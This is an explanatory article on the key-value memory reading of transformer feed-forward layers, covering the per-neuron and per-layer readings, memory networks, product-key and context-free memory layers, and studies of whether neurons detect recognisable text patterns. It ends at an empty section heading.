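# The key-value memory interpretation of transformer feed-forward layers

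## What a feed-forward layer computes and why it can be called a memory

Feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters of transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. The key-value memory interpretation describes each of these layers as a store of paired vectors. The layer compares its input with one vector of each pair, the key, and adds the other, the value, to its output in proportion to the match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the interpretation its best-known form and tested it on a trained model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, later proposed a different version, which treats the second half of the layer as a single memory, and used it to change individual facts in a model.

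### The layer's place in a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token. From then on each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component of the network reads from that vector and adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard GPT-style design in these terms. The network is a stack of blocks, and each block makes two additions at every position:

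x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FF(x_mid)

Most models also rescale the vector just before each step, which the equations leave out.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, several attention heads compute weights over the current and earlier positions and add a weighted mix of information from them to the current vector. The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) takes only the vector at one position and returns one vector, applying the same weights at every position. Its input can still reflect the wider text, because attention has already added information from other positions. By the time the vector for "Needle" reaches a feed-forward layer halfway through the network, it may well carry the information that the preceding word was "Space".

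After the last block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual-stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the scores are, apart from rescaling, a sum of contributions from the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the original token vector. It therefore makes sense to ask what one feed-forward layer, or one small part of it, contributed to a prediction.

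### How many of the parameters it holds

The attention step in a standard block has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward layer has two matrices, one that expands the vector from d numbers to d_m and one that brings it back to d. With the usual choice of d_m = 4d, these have 8d² parameters. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, d is 1,024 and d_m is 4,096, so each of the 16 blocks has about 4.2 million attention parameters and 8.4 million feed-forward parameters. This ratio is why feed-forward layers are often said to hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, though the figure covers only the blocks. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) counts about 12d² parameters per block, plus embedding and unembedding matrices whose size depends on the vocabulary.

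The feed-forward share is usually larger in newer models. Many let several attention heads use the same keys and values, which shrinks the attention step. *SARATHI* (2026), a paper on making language models smaller, puts the feed-forward share at over 80% of each block in such models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The share is larger still in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward layer in a block with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to pick a few for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters under the MLP and 0.96 billion under attention, although each token uses only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer.

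A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that association somewhere in its weights. Most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers, so those layers are an obvious place to look. But their share of the weights doesn't show what form the association takes or whether it is stored in one place.

### From two matrices to a sum over neurons

Leaving out bias terms, Geva and colleagues write the layer as

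FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the input, a row of d numbers. K and V are the two weight matrices, each with d_m rows of length d. The function f is a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Multiplying x by Kᵀ produces d_m dot products, one for each row of K. A dot product is large when the input points in the same direction as the row, zero when the two are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The nonlinearity then converts each dot product into a coefficient. Finally, multiplying the list of coefficients by V amounts to scaling each row of V by its coefficient and adding up the results. If kᵢ is the i-th row of K and vᵢ the i-th row of V, then

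FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron, which consists of a key kᵢ, a coefficient mᵢ that depends on the input, and a value vᵢ.

A layer with three neurons and d = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is x = (2, 1) and f is ReLU.

| Neuron | Key | x · key | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
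| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The output is (3, 2), and the block adds it to the residual stream, which becomes (5, 3). Neuron 3 has the longest value vector but contributes nothing, because its key points away from the input. The layer resembles a memory in that the keys determine which stored vectors come out, and how strongly. Its formula is also nearly the same as that of an older kind of network designed as a memory, which uses a softmax instead of f.

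The resemblance to an ordinary lookup table is looser. Some recent models contain real lookup tables next to their feed-forward layers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Li (2026) ran on a laptop in *DeepInfer-Mac*, has large tables called Engram. The model hashes a short run of the current tokens to get the addresses of particular rows, and reads only those rows. A feed-forward layer has no addresses and instead computes a dot product with every key. A partial match counts partially, and the output blends all the values with non-zero coefficients. *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2023) shows that even a mixture-of-experts layer fits this description. The experts divide the key-value pairs into groups, the router skips most of the groups, and each remaining coefficient is multiplied by the router's score for its group.

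Without the ReLU nonlinearity, neuron 3 would contribute −2 × (5, 5), and the output would be (−7, −8). With no f between them, the two matrices would also merge into one, KᵀV, which many different sets of keys and values could produce. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden numbers and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output, so no particular set of hidden directions can be singled out as "the" keys. When a nonlinearity acts on each hidden number separately, such a rotation would generally change the output. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own, though it doesn't guarantee that they do.

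Papers lay out the matrices differently, which causes some confusion, but the key and value vectors are the same in every case. Csordás and colleagues use column vectors and write W₂f(W₁x), so the keys are the rows of the first matrix and the values are the columns of the second. The terms "first-layer row" and "second-layer column" follow this layout. Ferrando and colleagues put the keys in the columns of the first matrix and the values in the rows of the second.

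The formula is different for most recent models because their feed-forward layers are gated. These layers have a third matrix, and each coefficient depends on two dot products. The output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the latest architectures as having largely converged on this gated design.

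### Two readings of "key" and "value"

So far a key has meant a row of weights. This per-neuron reading goes back to Geva and colleagues and remains standard. For example, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a key weight together with a value weight.

Meng and colleagues use "key" and "value" differently. Their key is the whole list of hidden activations (m₁, m₂, …) that the layer computes for a given input, and the second matrix maps this key to a value. They treat the second matrix as a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors and returns approximately one vector of a pair when multiplied by the other. They note that this differs from the per-neuron view. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, call the two readings per-neuron and per-layer and compare them roughly as follows.

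| | Per-neuron reading | Per-layer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Key | One first-layer row | The whole vector of hidden activations |
| Value | The matching second-layer column | What the second matrix returns for that vector |
| Length of a key | d | d_m |
| Effect of a new input | Keys and values stay the same, coefficients change | Key and value generally change |
| Number of keys | d_m in each layer | No fixed number |
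| Keys in the example | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

If the input in the three-neuron example changes to x = (−1, 1), the dot products become −1, 1 and 1, so the coefficients are 0, 1 and 1 and the output is (3, 0) + (5, 5) = (8, 5). In the per-neuron reading, the same three keys match the input to different degrees than before, whereas in the per-layer reading, the layer produces a new key, (0, 1, 1), and retrieves a new value, (8, 5).

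The per-neuron and per-layer readings coincide when a single neuron is active. For x = (−1, 0), the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, and the output is exactly neuron 3's value, (5, 5), so looking up the hidden vector (0, 0, 1) is the same operation as reading out neuron 3. Benz and colleagues remark that the two readings coincide if one re-expresses the layer in terms of suitably sparse units. When many neurons are active at once, the readings differ, and so does the evidence for them. An association could be spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which makes sense alone, and the second matrix could still map the combined activation to the right answer. That would count against the per-neuron reading but not the per-layer reading.

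Authors don't always say which sense of "key" they mean. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, name the first weight matrix W_K, with K for key, but also describe the layer as creating "keys (activations)" from its input. It is worth checking whether a paper's keys are weights or activations before comparing its results with those of other papers.

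The words "key" and "value" have a third meaning in attention. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position, and compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. These keys and values are computed from the input text, and their number grows with its length. Meng and colleagues state in a footnote that their keys and values are unrelated to these.

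### What the formula leaves open

The sum over neurons is an identity that holds for any two-layer network of this shape, whether or not the network has learned anything. Even if K and V contain random numbers, every output is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors. Any such layer can therefore be called a key-value memory before anything is known about what it learned.

The interpretation becomes a claim about trained models when it says what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues present this claim separately from the algebra, conjecturing that each key captures a particular pattern, or set of patterns, in the preceding text, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow. Either part could be false of a given model. Later papers often don't separate the conjecture from the algebra. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026),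 for instance, presents the sum as background and then immediately describes a neuron's activation as a measure of how well the input matches the key's "learned pattern". Experiments are needed to show that there is a pattern a person could recognise, because the layer's definition guarantees only the dot product.

Random networks are a useful check on such experiments. Ye and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from neuron activations. The classifier scored 0.83 on average with neurons from the trained model Gemma-2-2B and 0.80 with neurons from a randomly initialised transformer. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that training stored anything in particular in the neurons.

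The formula holds however keys and values are paired, so whether a model learns its pairing has to be checked separately. In the example, moving the values one place up, so that neuron 1 has (3, 0), neuron 2 has (5, 5) and neuron 3 has (0, 1), changes the output for x = (2, 1) from (3, 2) to (11, 5), but the formula describes both layers equally well. Before training, the pairing is arbitrary because each neuron's key and value start out as independent random draws. To test whether trained models learn a pairing, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. They then computed a score that depends on which value goes with which key, and compared it with the scores of the same layer after random re-pairings. The untrained models scored within the range of the re-pairings, while every model they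 trained scored above all of them.

Training therefore ties particular values to particular keys, as a memory would require, but the link that Oh and colleagues measured is not obviously between a pattern and the content stored for it. In their medium-sized models, with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons had a value pointing more than 90 degrees away from the direction that activates the neuron, compared with half before training. Such a neuron partly cancels the signal that activated it. Its value might also supply stored content, since one vector can do both. Finding out requires looking at which texts activate the neuron and which tokens its value makes more likely.

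## Feed-forward layers as attention over fixed vectors

The comparison between feed-forward layers and memories predates the experiments of Geva and colleagues. It goes back to memory networks, question-answering systems that stored a list of vectors and weighted each one by how well it matched a question. Feed-forward layers and attention both use nearly the same formula. Several groups have tested how far the resemblance goes by building transformers in which an explicit memory replaces the feed-forward layer.

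### Memory networks

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that answers questions about short texts. In one example, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The network turns each sentence into two vectors, which later papers would call a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and turns the question into a query q. It then computes

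pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

The first line is a softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights add up to one, so o is a weighted average of the values. The network adds o to q and uses the sum either to predict the answer or as the query for another lookup. Answering the apple question requires information from two sentences, one about where Sam went and one about dropping the apple. On a set of questions that each need two sentences, the error rate fell from 62% with one lookup to 15.6% with two.

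An earlier memory network picked the single best match at each step instead of averaging. Error signals can't pass backwards through that kind of selection, so the training data had to mark which sentences mattered for each question. They can pass through a softmax average, which made it possible to train without those marks.

In the 2015 network, both vectors of a pair come from the same sentence. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller et al., 2016) lets them come from different pieces of text, because a key should resemble the question and a value should resemble the answer. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key consists of the film and the relation "directed by", and the value is Ridley Scott. This entry answers who directed the film but not what Scott directed, so the memory also stores the reversed fact. For ordinary documents, the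 key is a window of several words and the value is the word at its centre or the article's title. On questions about films, separate keys and values raised accuracy from 78.5% to 93.9% when the memory held a database of facts, and from 69.9% to 76.2% when it held Wikipedia articles.

The designers of these systems chose what each entry contained, and anyone could read the stored text. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are numbers learned in training, with no text attached.

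### Replacing ReLU with softmax

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit the authors of the original transformer with first pointing out that the feed-forward layer can be read as a key-value memory, in an appendix to one version of their 2017 paper. (The main subject of Irie and colleagues is a different memory, whose keys are the inputs a linear layer received during training.) Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, then turned the remark into a new kind of layer. The derivation starts from the full feed-forward layer, including its bias terms b and c:

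FF(x) = ReLU(xKᵀ + b)V + c

The first step is to drop the biases. This costs little, because one can append a constant 1 to x and let each key absorb its own bias as an extra entry. The second step is to replace ReLU with softmax:

y = softmax(xKᵀ)V = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(x · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x · kⱼ)

This is the lookup a memory network performs with x as the query. An attention head does the same lookup, but it computes its keys and values from the text, as k_c = W_k x_c and v_c = W_v x_c for every position c it can attend to. In the modified feed-forward layer, the keys and values are the rows of K and V, which are the same for every text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that an attention layer also takes this form if everything it computes from the context is set to zero and only its learned position vectors are kept, since those vectors then serve as the fixed keys and values.

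*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) writes attention and feed-forward layers as one formula with different nonlinearities, softmax for attention and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues call softmax the only difference between a feed-forward layer and a neural memory, and describe feed-forward layers as "unnormalized" memories. This difference is large, as the three-neuron example from the previous section shows. Its keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its values are (0, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 5).

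| Input | Dot products | ReLU coefficients | ReLU output | Softmax weights | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, 0 | (3, 2) | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | (0.86, 0.79) |
| (4, 2) | 4, 2, −4 | 4, 2, 0 | (6, 4) | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | (0.36, 0.88) |
| (2, 3) | 2, 3, −2 | 2, 3, 0 | (9, 2) | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 | (2.21, 0.29) |
| (0, −1) | 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (2.58, 2.53) |

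When the input doubles from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the ReLU output doubles too. The softmax weights instead become more concentrated on neuron 1, whose weight rises from 0.72 to 0.88, and the output moves towards that neuron's value, (0, 1). No input could make the softmax layer return (6, 4), because a weighted average of the three values can't have a first number above 5.

Most models rescale the input first, so a real layer rarely receives the same vector at twice the length. The dot products still vary in size, because some inputs point more directly at the keys than others. A ReLU layer preserves this information by producing a larger output when the match is better. Softmax discards much of it, because its weights depend only on the differences between the dot products, and adding 10 to all of them would leave the weights unchanged. The weights also sum to one even when no key matches. For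 example, the input (0, −1) has no positive dot product with any key, so the ReLU layer adds nothing to the residual stream. The softmax layer returns (2.58, 2.53), most of it from neuron 3, whose key is at right angles to the input.

Softmax also makes each memory's weight depend on how well the other keys match. When the input changes from (2, 1) to (2, 3), neuron 1's dot product and ReLU coefficient both stay at 2, but its softmax weight falls from 0.72 to 0.27 because neuron 2 now matches better. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) notes that with ReLU, several keys can contribute strongly at once. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. A softmax that spread its weight over 1,000 equally good matches would give each a weight of only 0.001.

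"Retrieval" describes a softmax memory better than it describes an ordinary feed-forward layer. A softmax memory divides a fixed amount of weight among its entries, so it returns something close to a single value when one key matches much better than the rest. A feed-forward layer with ReLU instead adds up the values for all the keys that match.

### One layer for context and stored vectors

The layer that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built in 2019 does the work of both attention and the feed-forward layer. They call it an all-attention layer. Each head has N learned key-value pairs, the persistent vectors, and appends them to the keys and values that it computes from the text:

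keys: W_k x₁, …, W_k x_T, k₁, …, k_N

values: W_v x₁, …, W_v x_T, v₁, …, v_N

One softmax then assigns weights to all T + N pairs, so a strong match in the text leaves less weight for the persistent vectors, and vice versa. The block has no separate feed-forward layer. The vectors in each head are short, and all the heads together hold 2Nd numbers, as many as a feed-forward layer with N neurons, apart from biases. With several heads, the persistent vectors are more like several small feed-forward layers side by side than one large one.

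The tests used Wikipedia text, which the models predicted character by character (enwik8 and text8) or word by word (WikiText-103). Bits per character and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts the next item, so lower is better. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

| Test | All-attention network | Comparison model | Adaptive span in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small | 1.01 bits, 39M parameters | 1.02 bits, 39M | Yes |
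| enwik8, large | 0.98 bits, 114M | 0.98 bits, 209M | Yes |
| text8, large | 1.08 bits, 114M | 1.07 bits, 209M | Yes |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity 20.6, 133M | perplexity 24.0, 151M | No |

The improvement on WikiText-103 looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. The all-attention network used adaptive attention span, which lets each head learn how far back in the text to look, and the comparison model, Transformer-XL, did not. Some or all of the gain could come from this difference. In the character-level comparisons, both networks had adaptive span, and the two designs performed almost equally well at the same size. On enwik8, the large all-attention network also matched the comparison model with little more than half the parameters, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary transformer with adaptive span at 114 million parameters, which might have done just as well.

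Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried variants of the large network on text8:

- Without any persistent vectors, the network performed poorly. It had also lost about two-thirds of its parameters, with 38 million remaining, so the result shows that the vectors matter but not that they matter as memories.
- With one softmax for the context and another for the persistent vectors, it did worse than with a joint softmax. Competition between the text and the stored vectors seems to have helped.
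- With half of the heads restricted to the context and the other half to the persistent vectors, it did badly, although this variant also left half of its persistent vectors unused.
- An ordinary transformer with softmax instead of ReLU in its feed-forward layers did worse than the all-attention network. It had the same number of parameters but 24 blocks instead of 36.

They conclude from the last variant that switching from ReLU to softmax is not enough by itself to explain their results. The variants don't include the same 24-block network with ReLU, so the experiment doesn't show which nonlinearity is better in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

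Attention over fixed vectors can evidently replace feed-forward layers in a network trained that way, but this doesn't show that ordinary feed-forward layers already work like attention over fixed vectors. Geva and colleagues likewise object that the experiment provides little insight into what feed-forward layers do in a standard transformer.

### Memories with millions of entries

If feed-forward layers are memories, an obvious way to improve them is to add many more entries and read only a few at a time. But comparing the input with every key becomes too slow with a million keys. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues solved this in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) by building each key from two halves. The layer has two lists of half-keys, and each pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second forms a full key with its own value vector. Two lists of 1,024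 half-keys therefore give 1,024², or about a million, full keys.

To find the best k keys, the layer also splits the query into two halves and scores each half against its own list. The score of a full key is the sum of its two half-scores. Suppose the half-scores are 5, 3 and 1 in the first list and 4, 1 and 0 in the second, and the layer needs the two best of the nine keys. It keeps the top two half-keys from each list and adds their scores in every combination, which gives 9, 6, 7 and 4, so the best keys score 9 and 7. It can ignore the half-key that scored 1 in the first list because replacing it with either of the two better half-keys would raise the full key's score, so at least two keys score higher than any key containing it. The search is therefore exact, and with a million keys it takes about a thousand times fewer operations than comparing the query with all of them. The layer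 then applies a softmax to the k best scores and uses the resulting weights to average the corresponding values.

In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues used a memory of 262,144 entries and four heads that each read 32 of them, so the model reads at most 128 values per token, or 0.05% of the memory. They replaced the feed-forward layer with this memory in one to three blocks. A 12-block model reached a perplexity of 15.6 with one memory and 17.7 without it. A 24-block model without a memory reached 16.0 and ran about half as fast as the 12-block model with one. Much of a large memory can go unused, though. With a million entries, the model read only 25.8% of them across the test set. Normalising the queries raised this to 80.3% and lowered the perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0.

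In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) scaled the same search to 64 million entries with 128 billion parameters. They argue that ordinary layers can learn simple associations, such as the capitals of countries, but that a lookup stores them more efficiently. The gains were mainly on factual questions. Adding the largest memory to a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised its score from 7.8 to 20.8 on Natural Questions and from 32.6 to 62.1 on TriviaQA, but only from 72.7 to 77.3 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Storage alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the model with a smaller memory also beat a mixture-of-experts model with about the same number of parameters, by 42.9 to 31.5 on TriviaQA.

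Berges and colleagues also compared their design with PEER, a layer that comes even closer to the per-neuron reading. Each PEER entry holds two vectors, one to multiply with the input and one to write out, which together form a rank-one matrix. The layer looks up several entries and assembles them into a small feed-forward layer for the current token, so in effect it retrieves whole neurons, while a product-key memory retrieves only values. PEER performed about as well as a plain memory layer with the same number of parameters, but worse than their improved memory layer.

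Memory layers don't work well as a complete replacement for feed-forward layers. Berges and colleagues replaced feed-forward layers with memory layers that all share one pool of entries. Performance improved as they went from one memory layer to three but got worse beyond that, and with six the loss was back to where it had been with one. They conclude that a model needs both kinds of layer. Some of the decline may come from having fewer parameters, since each replacement removes a feed-forward layer's parameters and the shared pool doesn't grow. Their best version isn't a pure lookup, because it multiplies what it reads from the memory by numbers computed from the input and then passes the result through another matrix.

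### Feed-forward layers that receive no context

All the memories so far receive a query from the residual stream, which reflects the surrounding text. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed that too. In their model, every feed-forward layer receives only the embedding e, the vector that the model looks up for the current token before the first block:

x_new = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions) + FF(e)

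The layer gets the same input for "Needle" in a sentence about Seattle as in one about sewing, so only attention can distinguish the two uses. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer has 128,256 possible inputs. After training, one can compute all the outputs in advance and replace the layer with a table that has one row per token. The layer is then a literal lookup table, like the Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but its addresses are single tokens and it has no ordinary feed-forward layer beside it.

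MemoryLLM predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer of the same total size. After training on 50 billion tokens, the version with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for the ordinary model. Even with 1.2 billion parameters, MemoryLLM only reached 20.9. It compares better if we count only active parameters, leaving out those that tables can replace. The 737-million version has 245 million active parameters, and it beat an ordinary model with 265 million, which scored 23.2. The gap to ordinary models of equal total size narrowed with longer training.

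Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM. It gives three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a linear module that reads the residual stream, while the other five-eighths respond only to the current token. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model performed nearly as well as the ordinary one. A large share of the feed-forward parameters can therefore be useful without context if the model is trained that way from the start. The result doesn't establish that an ordinary model's layers divide in the same proportions.

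Jaiswal and colleagues also tested what the context-free layers contribute by scaling down the layers' output in a trained model. At half strength, the model's score fell by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 11% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and by 1% on BoolQ. They interpret this as evidence that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. The contrast is less clear than it looks, partly because BoolQ and Winogrande, two of the four reasoning tests, offer only two possible answers. The model at full strength scored just 0.62 and 0.52 on them, so its scores had little room to fall. The largest drop, 70%, was on LAMBADA, which they count as a recall test, although it asks for the last word of a passage and the answer usually depends on the passage.

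They also found that tokens with related meanings, such as personal names or places, tend to activate the same keys. This fits the idea of a memory with organised contents, but it could also happen with random keys, because related tokens usually have similar embeddings, and similar inputs have similar dot products with any set of keys.

For ordinary feed-forward layers, the most informative result is MemoryLLM's loss of accuracy. If ordinary layers only stored facts about individual tokens, cutting them off from the context should not have reduced accuracy. But MemoryLLM's layers lose access both to other tokens and to the output of earlier feed-forward layers, so the perplexity gap doesn't show how much each of these matters. The product-key experiments suggest that a memory works better when earlier layers have processed its query. When Lample and colleagues moved their memory through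 a six-block model, it helped least in the first block, with a perplexity of 21.5, and most in the fifth, with 19.8. A similar model without a memory scored 23.0.

The keys of an ordinary layer can thus respond to combinations of words and to information that earlier layers have computed about the text. This makes the keys more useful but harder to study. A researcher can list every possible query in MemoryLLM and see which keys each one activates, but an ordinary model has far too many possible queries to list.

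## Do first-layer rows detect recognisable patterns?

Geva and colleagues tested the first half of their conjecture, that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text, by running a large amount of text through an ordinary model and seeing which passages most activated individual neurons. Later studies have used stricter tests, and together they support the weaker claim that many first-layer rows respond to something a person can describe, though the description rarely accounts for all of a neuron's activity.

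### Reading the top 25 examples

The model has 247 million parameters and learned from the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, which contain over 100 million tokens. Its 16 layers have 65,536 keys in total. Geva and colleagues picked ten keys at random from each layer and took the same steps for each of these 160 keys:

1. They split the training text into sentences and took every prefix of every sentence. For example, "I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
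2. They ran each prefix through the model and computed the key's coefficient, ReLU(x · k), at the last token.
3. They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients.
4. A graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 prefixes shared, described them and marked which prefixes contained them. The student also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

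The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and the prefixes often ended with the same word. Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes came from similar contexts but shared less wording.

| Layer | Pattern | Type | One of the top prefixes |
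|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | Being part of something | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
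| 16 | Television shows | Semantic | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

Geva and colleagues also tested the difference between lower and upper layers without human judges. They took 1,600 keys, 100 from each layer, and the top 50 prefixes for each key. Then they removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the idea that upper-layer keys depend less on particular words.

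The removal test is weaker evidence that keys detect patterns at all. The model computes the coefficient from the vector at the last position, which starts out as the embedding of the last token. Removing that token means the model computes the coefficient from a different token's vector. The coefficient would then probably fall with almost any vector as the key, especially because the test uses only the prefixes that originally had the highest coefficients.

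### The "press" neuron

Geva and colleagues printed all 25 prefixes for key 895 in layer 5. The student who annotated them found a shallow pattern in 21 prefixes, which end with the word "press", and a semantic pattern in four, which relate to the press or news. The 21 include "The player is able to press", "At post-game press" and "Groening told the press". One of the four ends with "news" instead of "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of them end with "switched", and the third is "Space Gun was well received by the video game", where "press" would be a natural next word.

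The main pattern is clearly the word "press" rather than any one meaning of it, since the prefixes are about pressing buttons, talking to journalists and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. A key that pointed roughly in the direction of the embedding of "press" could produce much the same list.

The student's labels are more debatable. The prefixes that end with "post-game press" and "gaming press" don't have the semantic label, although both are about journalists. Eleven of the 25 prefixes contain a form of "game" or "player", far more than the required three, but the student didn't list games as a pattern. That may have been right, because Wikipedia has many articles about video games and sport. Without knowing how often such words occur in other prefixes, one can't tell whether the key responds to them. Each key had only one annotator, and a second might well have made a different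 list.

### What the top examples leave out

The top 25 examples that annotators saw for a neuron are also a tiny fraction of the prefixes that activate it. A typical prefix activates 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, so the average neuron must be active on a similar share of prefixes. The training set has over 100 million prefixes, so an average neuron is active on at least ten million of them.

The "press" neuron may therefore have small positive coefficients for thousands of other words. Each would contribute little to the output, but together they could matter more than the rare strong ones. *Beyond Top Activations* makes a similar complaint about studies in which paid raters judge descriptions of neurons. The raters usually see only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable. The paper proposes a way to select the most informative inputs from a wider range,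 which cut the number needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

### Patterns in random directions

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how top examples can mislead. BERT is an older transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and called each coordinate a neuron. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what particular songs mean. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron begin with dates. In a set of novels, the top sentences describe characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

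Each of these patterns would look convincing to someone who used only one of the three sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four sources.

They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a randomly chosen direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top sentences or random ones.

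| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. Each source of text also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction are of a different kind in each source.

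This result doesn't carry over directly to feed-forward keys, because the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's output vector. They aren't hidden units of a feed-forward layer, where the nonlinearity gives individual neurons a special status. Trained keys might well do better than random directions. But Geva and colleagues also ranked texts by their dot product with a vector, and ReLU leaves the order of the positive values unchanged, so the same illusion could arise. They didn't control for this by mixing random vectors in among the trained keys without telling the annotators which were which, and they used only text from Wikipedia.

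The results for random sentences also make it less impressive that the students found a pattern for every key. Annotators reported a pattern in about a third of their individual verdicts on random sets. They needed three sentences out of ten for a pattern, whereas the students had an easier threshold of three prefixes out of 25. The coverage of 65% to 80% is harder to attribute to chance, but it may not distinguish trained keys from random directions. In the BERT study, the patterns annotators found covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

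Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Such a trend held in all four sources for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce. They needed the whole range of activations to find these relationships.

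### Word detectors, dead neurons and positions

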